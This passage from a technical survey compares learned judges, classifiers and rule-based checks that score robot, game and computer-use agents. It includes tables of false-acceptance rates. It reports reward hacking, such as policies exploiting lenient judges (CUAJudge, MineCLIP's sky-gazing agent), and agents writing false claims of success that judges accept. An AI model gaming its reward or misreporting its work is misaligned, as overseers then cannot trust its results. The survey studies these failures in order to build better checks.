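| CLIP4MC | 39.8% | 45.9% | 30.6% | 26.1% |

The middle row shows that cleaner data helped by itself and that the new training procedure added a further gain. Each figure averages only four training runs, which varied widely, and all the agents also received a bonus for a real kill, but no judge was used to measure these success rates. On four easier harvesting and combat tasks, CLIP4MC's advantage was much smaller.

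While hunting chickens, the agent trained on the released MineCLIP tended to keep looking at the sky. Jiang and colleagues infer that MineCLIP gave views of the sky a high score. If MineCLIP had also been used to measure the success rate, looking at the sky might have been counted as hunting.

A program could check for the hole independently by comparing the blocks around the agent before and after the episode and looking for a pit of some minimum depth. This would need a definition of a hole, which an agent might also exploit, but the definition wouldn't favour either judge. Alternatively, people could watch shuffled recordings of both agents, without knowing which agent is which, and say whether each one shows a hole. Fan and colleagues' 91.6% success rate for digging a hole needs the same kind of check, because it also came from MineCLIP.

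### Classifiers on real robots

Judging one robot on a few fixed tasks, through one camera, is easier than judging thousands of games. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) used such narrow judges to test policies on robot arms around the clock. For each of three scenes, they labelled about 1,000 images and fine-tuned PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, to answer a question such as "is the drawer open?" They used each resulting classifier only once its accuracy passed 95%. If it fell short, they collected images it had got wrong and trained it again. A separate learned policy put the objects back after each attempt.

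The researchers tested six policies on five tasks, with 50 automatic and 50 human-supervised attempts for each combination. Success rates from the two methods had an average correlation of 0.942. Simulations of two of the scenes matched the real results less closely. Open π₀ put an eggplant in a sink in 47 of 50 attempts according to both people and the classifier, but in only 6 of 50 in the simulator. Classifying success in the real scene was more useful here than having exact state from an inaccurate simulation.

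A high correlation is easier to reach when some policies nearly always succeed and others nearly always fail, as they did on the drawer tasks. Cloth folding had a narrower range:

| Policy | Folds out of 50, automatic | Folds out of 50, people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 13 | 12 |
| Open π₀ | 12 | 3 |
| SuSIE | 9 | 10 |
| MiniVLA | 8 | 8 |
| Octo | 4 | 2 |
| SuSIE-LL | 0 | 0 |

The correlation for this task is about 0.72, and Open π₀ moves from fourth place to second. Because the attempts were separate, part of the gap could be luck, but chance alone would produce a gap this wide only two or three times in a hundred. People counted the cloth as folded if it was at least a quarter of the way over. The classifier answered only whether it was "folded or unfolded", which leaves it unclear how a partial fold should count.

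Across all 30 combinations of policy and task, the automatic count was higher in ten, lower in two and the same in 18. This suggests that the system more often mistakes failures for successes than the reverse. Zhou and colleagues checked 50 attempts at the eggplant task by hand and found three false positives, which they traced to the robot's failure to reset the scene. An eggplant left in the sink by the previous attempt looks like a success to a classifier that sees only the final image. The red cup that was on the shelf at the start poses the same problem.

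Socks were harder to judge. In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) wanted a robot to practise folding a sock and learn from its own successes. They first wrote rules based on the sock's shape and area, which had false-positive and false-negative rates of around 20%. They then trained an image classifier on the last five frames of each attempt, using 200 human demonstrations and about 700 hand-labelled robot attempts. Its error on new examples was about 15%.

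An error rate of 15% is high for selecting training data. The robot succeeded in about 30% of attempts. If the classifier made errors at the same rate on successes and failures, it would correctly accept 25.5% of all attempts and wrongly accept 10.5%, so 29% of the accepted attempts the robot learned from would be failures. One common failure was a sock folded twice in the shape of a Z, which is hard to recognise without depth information. Some attempts were hard even for people to label.

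Mirchandani and colleagues tried a shorter, stiffer sock and a table with more friction, then gave up on folding and had the robot hang an oven mitt on a hook. A few lines of code could judge this new task almost perfectly by checking the colour at the hook and whether the gripper had stayed open. Researchers who need a reliable judge sensibly choose tasks that are easy to judge, and Zhou and colleagues used only classifiers that had passed a 95% threshold. Published accuracies therefore probably overstate how well a judge would do on a task chosen for its usefulness.

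### What a stricter threshold costs

A judge that outputs a probability can be made more cautious without retraining. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, the same base model as Robometer's, because the original was not accurate enough on their robot tasks. The judge watches an episode τ, reads the instruction I, and accepts the episode if the probability of answering "yes" is above a threshold α (unrelated to Krippendorff's):

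$$R(\tau) = 1 \;\text{ if }\; P(\text{yes} \mid \tau, I) > \alpha, \;\text{ otherwise }\; 0$$

Raising α can only turn acceptances into rejections. False positives fall or stay the same, and false negatives rise or stay the same. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds in 300. The following numbers are invented to show the trade:

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
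| Successes accepted | 270 | 210 |
| Successes missed | 30 | 90 |
| Failures accepted | 105 | 28 |
| Failures rejected | 595 | 672 |
| Precision | 72% | 88% |
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| F1 | 80% | 78% |
| Success rate the judge reports | 37.5% | 23.8% |

The strict threshold removes 77 failures from the accepted set but also removes 60 real successes. F1 gets slightly worse, although the accepted episodes are much better training examples. Neither threshold gives an accurate measurement of the robot's 30% success rate without a correction.

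Guo and colleagues had good reason to prefer precision. Their policy learns by copying only the episodes the judge accepts, so it learns the wrong behavior from an accepted failure, whereas a rejected success only wastes an episode. Many of the episodes are easy to replace because they come from a model that generates video of the robot. On a real arm, each rejected success wastes minutes of robot time and perhaps a person's help to reset the scene.

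A strict judge also misses some kinds of success more than others, because it rejects those with a lower "yes" probability. The probability may be lower because the arm blocked the view or the object ended up far from the camera. If the probability is always low when the cup starts on the left of the worktop, the judge may discard nearly every success from there, and the robot gets almost no examples of that case. A higher threshold also doesn't remove failures that the judge scores as very likely successes. A cup that only appears from the camera's angle to be on the shelf might get a "yes" probability of 0.97, higher than many real successes.

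### Failures that nobody collected

None of these tests set out to measure a judge on episodes from a policy trained to raise that judge's scores. The 14 models in PlaySuite had no prior exposure to its judge, and the six policies that Zhou and colleagues tested were public models that existed before the classifiers. The sock-folding robot had learned by imitating people. Their failures were ordinary, such as a missed grasp, a half-folded cloth, or a character walking into a wall.

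The policy in *VLAW* comes closest to an exception. Guo and colleagues fine-tune the judge in the first round, and the policy then trains on episodes the judge accepted. People label a new batch of real episodes in every round, so comparing the judge's verdicts with those labels would show whether its false-positive rate rises over the rounds.

A larger test set of the same kind would help less than it seems. The look-alike failure that took over in the toy calculation with the red cup began as one attempt in a thousand. A test with 100 randomly chosen failures from the starting policy would miss it nearly nine times out of ten. People picking failures by hand may be even less likely to include it, because they pick ones they can imagine. Someone choosing failed chicken hunts would probably not have thought to add one in which the hunter stares at the sky.

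## Computer-use agents: judges compared with people and with rule-based checks

Researchers can test a judge model more strictly on software tasks than on tasks in a real kitchen, because an edited file or a changed setting leaves an exact record that a program can check. They can then compare the judge's verdict on an episode with the program's result and a person's verdict. The judge usually gets screenshots or video of the screen, often with the text that the agent wrote as it worked.

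*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a language-model judge and rule-based checks with human judgment. It contains 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, each with a program that checks an average of about seven facts about the final state. People judged 120 completed episodes. The programs' verdicts matched theirs on 113 episodes, and the language-model judge's verdicts matched on 95. The judge had read the agent's log, picked out the steps most relevant to each requirement and called up more screenshots when it needed them. The gap was smaller on single requirements, where the programs agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%, but one wrong answer can overturn the verdict on a whole task.

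The mistakes the judge missed were often tiny on screen. An agent might type two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, or format the wrong selection. In a terminal, the decisive line may have scrolled out of view.

Two choices by Wei and colleagues helped the program. They left out 17 tasks that no program could fully check. Such tasks can depend on appearance, such as whether an arrow in a diagram joins the right boxes. They also repaired the programs before the final comparison, which raised the programs' agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1%. A language model helped find the bugs by judging 450 simple practice tasks. It disagreed with the program on 159, and the program was wrong in 76 of those.

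### Twenty-seven judges on 1,019 episodes

Sun, Cheng and colleagues published a broader test of the judges themselves in *OSReward* (July 2026). They collected episodes on the web, Android, Ubuntu and Windows from agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models. Three people independently labelled each episode after reviewing every screenshot, thought and action. They agreed on three quarters of the episodes, and two senior reviewers settled or discarded the rest. The final set has 440 successes and 579 failures, and the labelling took about 800 hours. A correct answer counted as a failure if the agent had guessed it instead of finding it on the machine, and the judges' instructions included the same rule.

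Each of the 27 judges received the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, judging 89.7% of episodes correctly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both reached 89.5%.

The researchers also put together a hard set of 284 episodes, mostly ones that had divided the human labellers, and made 70% of them failures. Claude Opus 4.8 was again the best, with 69.7%. A judge that rejected every episode would have scored the same. That judge would never recognise a success, though, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 accepted about 70% of successes and 30% of failures. Here are the acceptance rates for six of the judges:

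| Judge | Successes accepted, all episodes | Failures accepted, all episodes | Successes accepted, hard set | Failures accepted, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 11% | 70% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 12% | 66% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 20% | 91% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 8% | 30% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 31% | 91% | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 100% | 54% | 99% | 99% |

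Across all the judges, false acceptances were three times as common as false rejections, and for the strongest they were about twice as common. A small part of this imbalance comes from the test set, which has more failures than successes. Two thirds of all mistakes were acceptances of tasks that the agent had left incomplete. GPT-5.2 was one of the few strict judges, and on the hard set it rejected most of the real successes. All 27 judges are older than the strongest models of December 2026, so the ranking is out of date.

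Judges were more lenient on long episodes. Sun, Cheng and colleagues also compared eight judges with OSWorld's own rule-based checks on episodes from that benchmark. The share of failures that the judges accepted rose from 20% to 37% when episodes ran beyond 16 steps. The judges saw the last five screenshots, which can't confirm everything that a long task required.

### The agent's own account

The judges relied heavily on what the agent wrote. When the researchers removed both its reasoning and its log of actions, 22.7% of verdicts flipped and accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points. Removing only the reasoning flipped 11.6% and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Changes to the screenshots, such as showing three instead of five, flipped only 5–7%, about as many as the 6–9% that flipped when the same judge was run again on the same input with some randomness in its output.

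Accuracy fell when the text was removed, so the text must contain real evidence. For example, a log can show what the agent typed on a page missing from the last five screenshots. But the agent writes this text about its own work, and it can write "the file has been saved" whether or not the file exists. Several judges accepted one failed episode as successful even though the agent's account included a `git status` command that never appeared on the screen and produced no visible output.

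Lang and colleagues' theory excludes such claims, but they may be the easiest false successes for an agent to learn, since it has to change only a sentence. Sun, Cheng and colleagues say the judges are lenient because they rely on the text. This is plausible, but removing the text tested how much the judges depended on it overall, not whether they would catch more false claims without it.

Combining judges helped little. A majority vote among the top three gained about one point over the best single judge, because the three tended to be wrong about the same episodes. If three judges were each right 90% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right 97% of the time. On 99% of episodes, at least one judge in the pool was right. This is weak evidence that the judges could be combined well, since a judge that accepted everything and another that rejected everything would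 reach 100% by the same measure. Longer reasoning also helped only modestly, adding 2.8 points to the weakest judge tested and 0.4 to the strongest.

Price also limits the use of strong judges in training. A modest training run needs about 51,000 verdicts, which would cost around $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers therefore trained a small open judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, that would do the same work for about $68. They trained it on about 97,000 examples on which several strong judges had agreed, then on failures that look like successes. On the hard set, the share of failures it accepted fell from 86% to 42%, but the share of successes it accepted also fell, from 98% to 66%. Its labels came from other models, so it probably inherited any mistakes those models share.

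### Evidence for each requirement

More screenshots can make a judge worse. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a judge built on Qwen3-VL-8B on 123 episodes that could each be decided from a single screenshot. They always showed the judge that screenshot. As they added other screenshots from the same episode, the judge's F1 score fell from 68% to 61% and its precision from 56% to 45%. Adding meaningless images of the same size didn't lower F1, so the cause was competing content in the extra screenshots, not the longer input.

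*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, which Microsoft Research and the company Browserbase built on GPT-5.2. The model first writes a rubric from the task alone, because a model that has seen the episode tends to write criteria that fit what the agent did. It then rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and keeps the few most relevant as evidence for that criterion.

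Next, the verifier scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's text and then with the screenshots, which take precedence if the two conflict. In one episode the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a score by 6.2%, although the page it had opened showed 2.8%. A rubric written in advance can't list every unrequested side effect, so the verifier checks for these in a further pass. One agent, asked only to compare delivery times, put the product in the shopping cart.

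The verifier gives two scores. The outcome score is a yes or no to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score is

$$r_{\text{process}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} \text{points earned}_i}{\sum_{i \in A} \text{points available}_i}$$

where A is the set of criteria that apply to the episode. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page earns full marks for process and fails on outcome. The criteria are independent, so one early error doesn't cost marks twice. One agent had to find the member of two pop bands with the longest surname and report that person's net worth. It chose Timberlake over Kirkpatrick and lost marks for the choice, but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth.

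Rosset and colleagues compared the outcome scores with human labels on 140 episodes labelled in-house and 106 labelled by outside annotators. They also tested the judges from two earlier web-agent projects, WebVoyager and WebJudge, both as released and with GPT-5.2 as the underlying model:

| Judge | Failures accepted, in-house set | Successes rejected, in-house set | Failures accepted, outside set | Successes rejected, outside set |
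|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

With a newer model, the old judges accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes. The Universal Verifier accepted fewer failures than any of them, but it rejected about a third of real successes. It accepted 8% of failures on the outside set and 1% on the in-house set. The 8% is the fairer estimate, because the designers had used the in-house set to refine the verifier over 32 experiments. Even 8% is high when successes are rare. On the outside set, the verifier's F1 of 0.65 and recall of 0.69 imply a precision of about 61%, so nearly four in ten of the episodes it accepted were failures. All the episodes came from one small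 agent, Fara-7B.

The verifier agreed more closely with people after they had read its reasons. The outside annotators first judged each episode without the verifier's verdict, then again after reading its reasons. Between the two rounds, Cohen's κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) rose from 0.39 to 0.63, and the share of human-labelled successes that the verifier rejected fell from 62% to 35%. Of the 34 verdicts that people changed, 31 went from success to failure. Some changes were clearly corrections. For example, in a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions, the agent had set the right filters but missed a cheaper car in the results. Other annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation. The headline κ of 0.58, which slightly exceeds the agreement between two annotators, is much closer to the second-round figure than to the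 first.

### Judging from video alone

In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL to create ExeVRM, which judges an episode from the instruction and a video with one frame per step. ExeVRM does not receive the agent's reasoning or action log, so it can score agents of any design.

Small text has to stay legible, but a long high-resolution video takes up too much memory. ExeVRM therefore divides each frame into patches and discards the ones that add little. Neighbouring patches with similar features form a region, and the model drops large regions, such as an empty desktop background. It also drops a patch that has hardly changed since the last version it kept from the same position. If v_ref is that earlier version and v_t the current one, the test is

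$$\cos(v_{\text{ref}}, v_t) > 0.9999$$

A toolbar that stays the same for fifty steps is kept in the input only once, while a cell whose contents change stays in. This pruning let the researchers double the video's height from 360 to 720 pixels, which raised accuracy from 81.5% to 84.7% and recall from 80.5% to 87.7%.

On 789 test episodes, the 8-billion-parameter version of ExeVRM scored 84.7%, ahead of Seed-2.0 Pro (80.3%) and GPT-5.2 (75.0%). But on the part of the test made up of real agents' attempts at OSWorld tasks, it scored 82.5%, level with GPT-5.2 and behind Gemini 2.5 Pro (84.6%) and Seed-2.0 Pro (85.1%). In the rest of the test, many failures are recordings of a task done correctly, paired with a wrong instruction that GPT-5.2 wrote to sound plausible for the same screen. Many of ExeVRM's training examples were made the same way. As with the relabelled robot videos that Lee and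 colleagues used, a judge can learn to spot a mismatched instruction without getting better at spotting a failed attempt.

Leaving out the text also doesn't reveal what the screen never showed, such as whether the agent saved the document.

### Opening the file

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, October 2026), from Google and the University of Hong Kong, describes a verifier that can open files. After the agent has finished, the verifier looks around the machine to learn which applications, folders and databases exist before writing its list of requirements. For each requirement it chooses a check, such as a new screenshot, a file read or a database query. The verifier has read-only access, so it can't accidentally complete the task itself.

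The verifier treats the agent's closing message as a claim that needs evidence. On a live machine, it marks a requirement as met after one reading of stored data confirms it, and as unmet after two separate checks contradict it. Otherwise the requirement stays unknown. The episode passes if all essential requirements are met and fails if any is unmet. In all other cases, the verifier abstains.

The researchers compared it with a model that judges the recording in one pass, and with a program that a model writes for each task without first inspecting the machine. The verifier, the one-pass judge and the agents all ran on Gemini 3 Flash:

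| | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures accepted by the one-pass judge | 15.4% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| Failures accepted by the generated program | 16.9% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| Failures accepted by VeriCUA | 7.7% | 13.9% | 5.4% |
| Successes accepted by VeriCUA | 87.9% | 71.3% | 60.0% |
| Episodes VeriCUA decided | 82% | 78% | 70% |
| Accuracy on those episodes | 95.1% | 88.7% | 91.6% |

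The first four rows count an abstention as a rejection. VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of the episodes in which the agent falsely reported success. The generated program did badly on ScienceBoard, a set of tasks in scientific software, because a program written without looking at the machine can search for the result in the wrong place.

Agreement is measured against each benchmark's own rule-based check, and on AndroidWorld VeriCUA can read every data store that the check reads. High agreement therefore shows that VeriCUA can find the relevant record without a hand-written program for each task, but not that it would catch the check's mistakes.

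Access to the machine seems to matter more than reading the recording carefully. On OSReward's hard set, where no live machine exists, VeriCUA scored 70.4% with Gemini 3 Flash and 73.1% with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both scores are only slightly above the 69.7% that Claude Opus 4.8 reached in a single pass.

### When the rule is the one that is wrong

Rule-based checks reject correct work more often than *OpenComputer* might suggest. Wan and colleagues ran a judge based on GPT-5.5 on about 1,000 episodes that already had rule-based verdicts, and found 71 disagreements. A person rechecked each disagreement without knowing which verdict came from the model, and agreed with the model on 48 and the rule on 23. If both were right wherever they agreed, the model was wrong on about 2% of the episodes and the rule on about 5%. Nobody rechecked the episodes where they agreed, so the real error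 rates may be higher.

Rule-based checks tend to miss more successes, while model judges tend to accept more failures. On AgentRewardBench, a set of web episodes with human labels, 84% of the episodes that the rules accepted were real successes, but the rules found only 56% of all successes. For SeekJudge-9B, the model that Wan and colleagues trained, the figures were 74% and 79%. A rule can reject a valid answer that its author didn't foresee, or it can go out of date, for instance when a company in the question appoints a new chief executive. *OpenComputer* reduced both problems by choosing tasks that a program could check and by repairing the checks.

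The human labels are open to dispute too. An expert on Rosset's team reviewed 30 episodes that AgentRewardBench's annotators had marked as successes and judged eight of them to be failures.

SeekJudge splits the work of judging so that a small model can do it. It first turns each step into a few lines of text about what the agent clicked and what changed. It then reads this timeline and queries one screenshot at a time, for up to eight rounds. The output includes a grade for every step and seven scores for the whole trajectory, such as how complete the task is and how reliable the evidence of failure is. A small statistical model combines the trajectory scores into one number.

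### Training on the judge instead of the rule

Wan and colleagues then trained agents on this judge's score in place of the rule's. Each task gets eight attempts. If S_i is the judge's score for attempt i, and s_ik its grade for step k of N_i, the reward and the resulting training signal are

$$R_i = S_i + \frac{2}{N_i}\sum_{k=1}^{N_i} s_{ik}, \qquad A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

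with the mean and standard deviation taken over the eight attempts. Actions from attempts with a positive A_i become more likely. A judge that is equally generous to all eight does no harm, because only the differences count.

The researchers trained two models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on OSWorld tasks in the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress and the operating system. Averaged over the six combinations of model and task type, agents trained with SeekJudge succeeded on 29.8% of held-out tasks, and agents trained with the rule-based check succeeded on 26.5%. The gain of 3.3 percentage points is almost three times its standard error of 1.15 points. Agents trained with SeekJudge did better in five of the six combinations, though in one of those five the difference was less than a point.

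The rule itself was used to measure success on the held-out tasks, which should favour agents trained on it, so the result is more impressive. Agents trained on the rule did better on the training tasks, by about seven points. They may have learned habits that satisfied the checks for those tasks but didn't carry over to new ones. SeekJudge's finer grading doesn't explain its whole advantage. For UI-TARS on Impress, training with SeekJudge's score reduced to pass or fail still led to 35.9% success, compared with 30.4% for the rule and 38.8% for the full score.

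However, the judge wasn't independent of the rule, because before training the researchers had used about 1,000 attempts labelled by the rule to fit the model that combines the judge's scores. In the same Impress setting, a version fitted to other data reached 36.5%, so the advantage there doesn't depend on those labels. The tests were also small, with 12 to 24 training and test tasks per domain, and the standard error reflects variation between training runs, not the choice of tasks.

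An appendix on reward hacking tracks how far each judge's verdicts drifted from the rule's. Both scored every training attempt by Qwen3-VL-8B over 75 training steps. The comparison includes CUAJudge, which judges many screenshots at once against a checklist, and OS-Themis, which checks a series of milestones:

| Reward used in training | Rise in success by that reward | Rise by the rule | Rise the rule doesn't confirm | Success on held-out tasks |
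|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 16.0 points | 16.0 points | 0 | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | 4.2 points | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | 25.0 points | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | 2.9 points | 25.6% |

CUAJudge's scores showed by far the largest improvement, but its agents did worst on held-out tasks. Its pass rate was 7.4 percentage points below that of the rule-based check at the start of training and 17.7 points above it by the end. A correction based on the initial difference would have raised CUAJudge's final score even further above the rule's. Shifts like this make error rates measured before training unsafe to reuse.

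Nobody labelled these attempts by hand, so some of the unconfirmed rise may be real success that the rule rejected. That could explain much of SeekJudge's 4.2 points. It is less likely to explain CUAJudge's 25 points, because the tasks and the rule were the same and the agents gained so little elsewhere. OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise of the three judges, but it was so strict that its pass rate at the end was still 13.9 points below the rule's, and the agents trained with it learned little more than CUAJudge's.

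## Training a policy from scratch on a video judge's score

The computer-use agents that Wan and colleagues trained could already do some of their tasks before training. A harder test is to train a robot that starts out moving at random and learns only from the judge's score. The robot spends its early training in situations that demonstrations rarely show, such as hovering over an empty patch of table or nudging a can sideways. Whatever the judge rewards in those situations affects what the robot tries next.

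The experimenter keeps two records of the run. The policy receives the judge's score and nothing else. Separately, the simulator's success check, or a person with a tape mark on the table, records each real success, and neither the policy nor the judge sees that record. Together, perceived and true success distinguish four outcomes:

| Perceived success | True success | What happened |
|---|---|---|
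| High | High | The policy learned the task |
| High | Low | The policy learned to exploit the judge (reward hacking) |
| Low | Low | The policy found little that the judge rewarded |
| Low | High | The policy learned the task, though the judge underrated it |

Both curves are needed to tell the rows apart, because the first two rows look alike on the judge's curve and the middle two look alike on the true curve. The middle two need different fixes, since a judge that the policy has exploited scores some behavior too high, while a judge whose signal is too weak to learn from may give scores that are too low, or too erratic to show which movements help. Both curves also stay low if the learning algorithm couldn't solve the task with any reward, so it helps to train another policy on the environment reward for comparison.

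*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) plots perceived success against true success for 40 robot tasks. Perceived success is the highest progress score in each episode, averaged over episodes, and true success is the same average for the highest environment reward. Using the highest score gives random errors more weight, as did Du and colleagues' rule of passing an episode if any clip got a "yes". A noisy judge can therefore produce some perceived success before the policy has learned to exploit it. The task success rates are also lenient, because a can that the robot lifts briefly and then drops counts as picked up.

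### Rewards far from the goal

An earlier study, *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), found that adding a judge's score to a game's own reward can make an agent worse than training it on the game's reward alone. The study used three games that rarely give any reward: Montezuma's Revenge, the survival game Crafter, and a Minigrid task in which the agent must touch objects in a set order. A written walkthrough splits each game into instructions, and the judge scores how well recent play matches the current instruction, much as MineCLIP does. Once the scores for an instruction add up to a fixed total, the judge moves on to the next.

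The table gives results for a judge that looks only at the latest frame. The scores reflect how reliably the agent completes the instructions, and aren't comparable between games:

| Added to the game's reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Curiosity bonus for new observations | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Judge's score | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
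| Judge's score with the remedy described below | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Judge's score with the remedy, plus curiosity bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Part of the damage in Crafter came from the walkthrough, which had no advice on handling zombie attacks. In Montezuma's Revenge, a map of the rewards showed that the judge gave them across large parts of the room, even when the agent fell off a cliff. In Minigrid, the judge also missed many real successes, probably because the game's plain shapes look nothing like the photographs it was trained on.

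Tests on recorded clips had given little warning of the judge's errors. Huang and colleagues report that 98% of the Crafter judge's acceptances on held-out clips were correct, although the F1 score they report beside that figure is too low to be consistent with it. The judge still gave high scores when they reversed the frames, put "do not" in front of the instruction, showed only half of a two-part task or swapped the order of its parts, even though its training had included similar altered examples as negatives.

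### False positives against false negatives

Huang and colleagues tested which errors harmed training by replacing the judge with a program that read the game's internal state and made errors by design. One version left out the reward for some subgoals. Another rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 at some wrong places. False rewards lowered the agents' final scores more than missing rewards did.

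They then tested particular kinds of false positive in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. The middle column is the area under the reward curve, which is larger when the agent learns sooner:

| Added to the game's reward | Area under the curve | Success in reaching the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0% |
| Perfect judge | 0.29 | 100% |
| Curiosity bonus | 0.55 | 100% |
| Curiosity bonus and perfect judge | 0.61 | 100% |
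| Curiosity bonus and a judge that also pays near each subgoal | 0.18 | 73% |
| Curiosity bonus and a judge that ignores the order of subgoals | 0.05 | 17% |

The judge that gave reward whenever the agent was near a subgoal sometimes rewarded an agent that was falling off a cliff, because the fall took it close enough to the subgoal. Agents trained with the judge that ignored the order of the subgoals kept walking to the exit door without the key that opens it.

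Huang and colleagues treat the agent with only a curiosity bonus as having a judge that misses every success. Because this agent did far better than those rewarded for false positives, the researchers conclude that false positives are worse than missed successes. But the agent with no added reward also has, in effect, a judge that misses every success, and it never reached the exit. Missed successes did little harm to the first agent because curiosity gave it another reason to explore. When a policy's only reward is the judge's score, missed successes can prevent learning just as false positives can. The first comparison isn't quite even either, since removing a given share of the subgoals and adding rewards across the same share of the map are different amounts of error.

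There is still a good reason to expect false positives to do more harm. Huang and colleagues treat the judge's score as a guess, h(s), at how much reward the agent can still earn from state s. Let V\*(s) be the most it can really earn. A result from earlier work on guided reinforcement learning limits how much of a policy's shortfall can come from using the guess:

$$\text{bias} \le (1-\beta)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\Big]\right)$$

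Here β, between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of the guess, and Ṽ\* is the most the agent can earn once the guess counts as reward. The first average is over the path of the best policy, π\*, and grows when the guess is too low there. The second is over the states that the learning policy, π, visits, and grows when the guess is too high there. Training steers the learning policy towards states with high guesses but doesn't change the best policy's path, so overestimates can gain weight as training goes on, while underestimates can't. If the guess is cautious enough everywhere, the second average is never positive. The inequality gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that learning will be slower in any particular game.

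The proposed remedy, BiMI, makes the judge stricter and reduces the reward for anything it detects too often. For an instruction l and a stretch of play τ, the reward is

$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}\{\text{score}(\tau, l) \ge \hat q\} - p(l),\; 0\big)$$

The first term is 1 if the score reaches the threshold q̂ and 0 otherwise, and the agent can collect the reward only once. Huang and colleagues set q̂ so that about 90% of known matches between clips and instructions pass. They use only successes to set it, so it isn't guaranteed to reject any particular share of failures. The second term, p(l), is the share of steps in the previous round of play at which the judge detected the instruction. If it detects "climb the ladder" at 30% of steps, the reward drops to 0.7.

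With this remedy, the agent's score in Minigrid tripled. The fairer baseline is the curiosity bonus alone, which needs no judge. Adding the corrected judge to that bonus helped a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, made little difference in Minigrid and made results much worse in Crafter. An agent in Crafter has to drink repeatedly to survive, so reducing the reward for frequent events penalises it for doing so.

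### Forty tasks from random movements

Schroeder and colleagues removed every other source of help. Their robots began with random actions and learned without demonstrations, a curiosity bonus or any reward from the environment. The judge, SOLE-R1, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-8B. At each step it receives the instruction, the first frame, the most recent frames and its own previous estimate. It writes a short account of what has changed and whether the change helps, then gives a progress score p_t from −100 to 100. The reward is

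$$r_t = \psi\,\text{clip}(p_t, -c, c)$$

where the clip function cuts off values beyond ±c, and ψ sets the scale. This pays for the level of progress, not the change in it, so holding still near the goal keeps earning reward. Schroeder and colleagues also tried a form of reward based on changes, but found the simpler version sufficient.

The researchers worked hard to include failures in the videos they show the judge. In simulation, a program interrupts expert demonstrations with random actions that make the arm miss the object or lose its grip. In some videos, the arm then recovers. The program calculates progress from the distance between gripper and object and the distance between object and goal. For pick-and-place tasks, the videos are spread evenly over seven stages, from failing to approach the object to placing it. Videos of real robots lack these measurements, so the researchers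 play some stretches backwards and measure progress by time.

The 40 tasks came from four simulators and a real tabletop, and included picking up cans, opening drawers, pressing buttons and sliding a puck into a net. Policies trained on SOLE-R1's score succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks. Policies trained with GPT-5 as the judge did so on 7 tasks, and those trained with Gemini-3-Pro on 5. Robometer, RoboReward and a similar judge called ReWiND produced policies that succeeded more than 40% of the time on four tasks in one simulator, Meta-World, and almost never elsewhere. On the real robot, Schroeder and colleagues stopped each SOLE-R1 run after two hours, or roughly 150 attempts.

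The simulation results are averages of three training runs per task, while the real-robot results come from a single run per task. Not all the scenes were new to SOLE-R1, because its training data included about 500,000 examples of reasoning about LIBERO, one of the four simulators.

When policies trained with GPT-5 or Gemini as the judge failed, perceived success was usually high and true success was near zero. In most failures with SOLE-R1, both were low. The robot would hover near an object, tap a handle over and over, or grip something repeatedly without moving it, and SOLE-R1 gave low scores throughout. In many of these cases, its scores also correlated poorly with the environment reward, so they provided little information about how to improve.

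The researchers reviewed 100 episodes by hand and assigned each failure a main cause:

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
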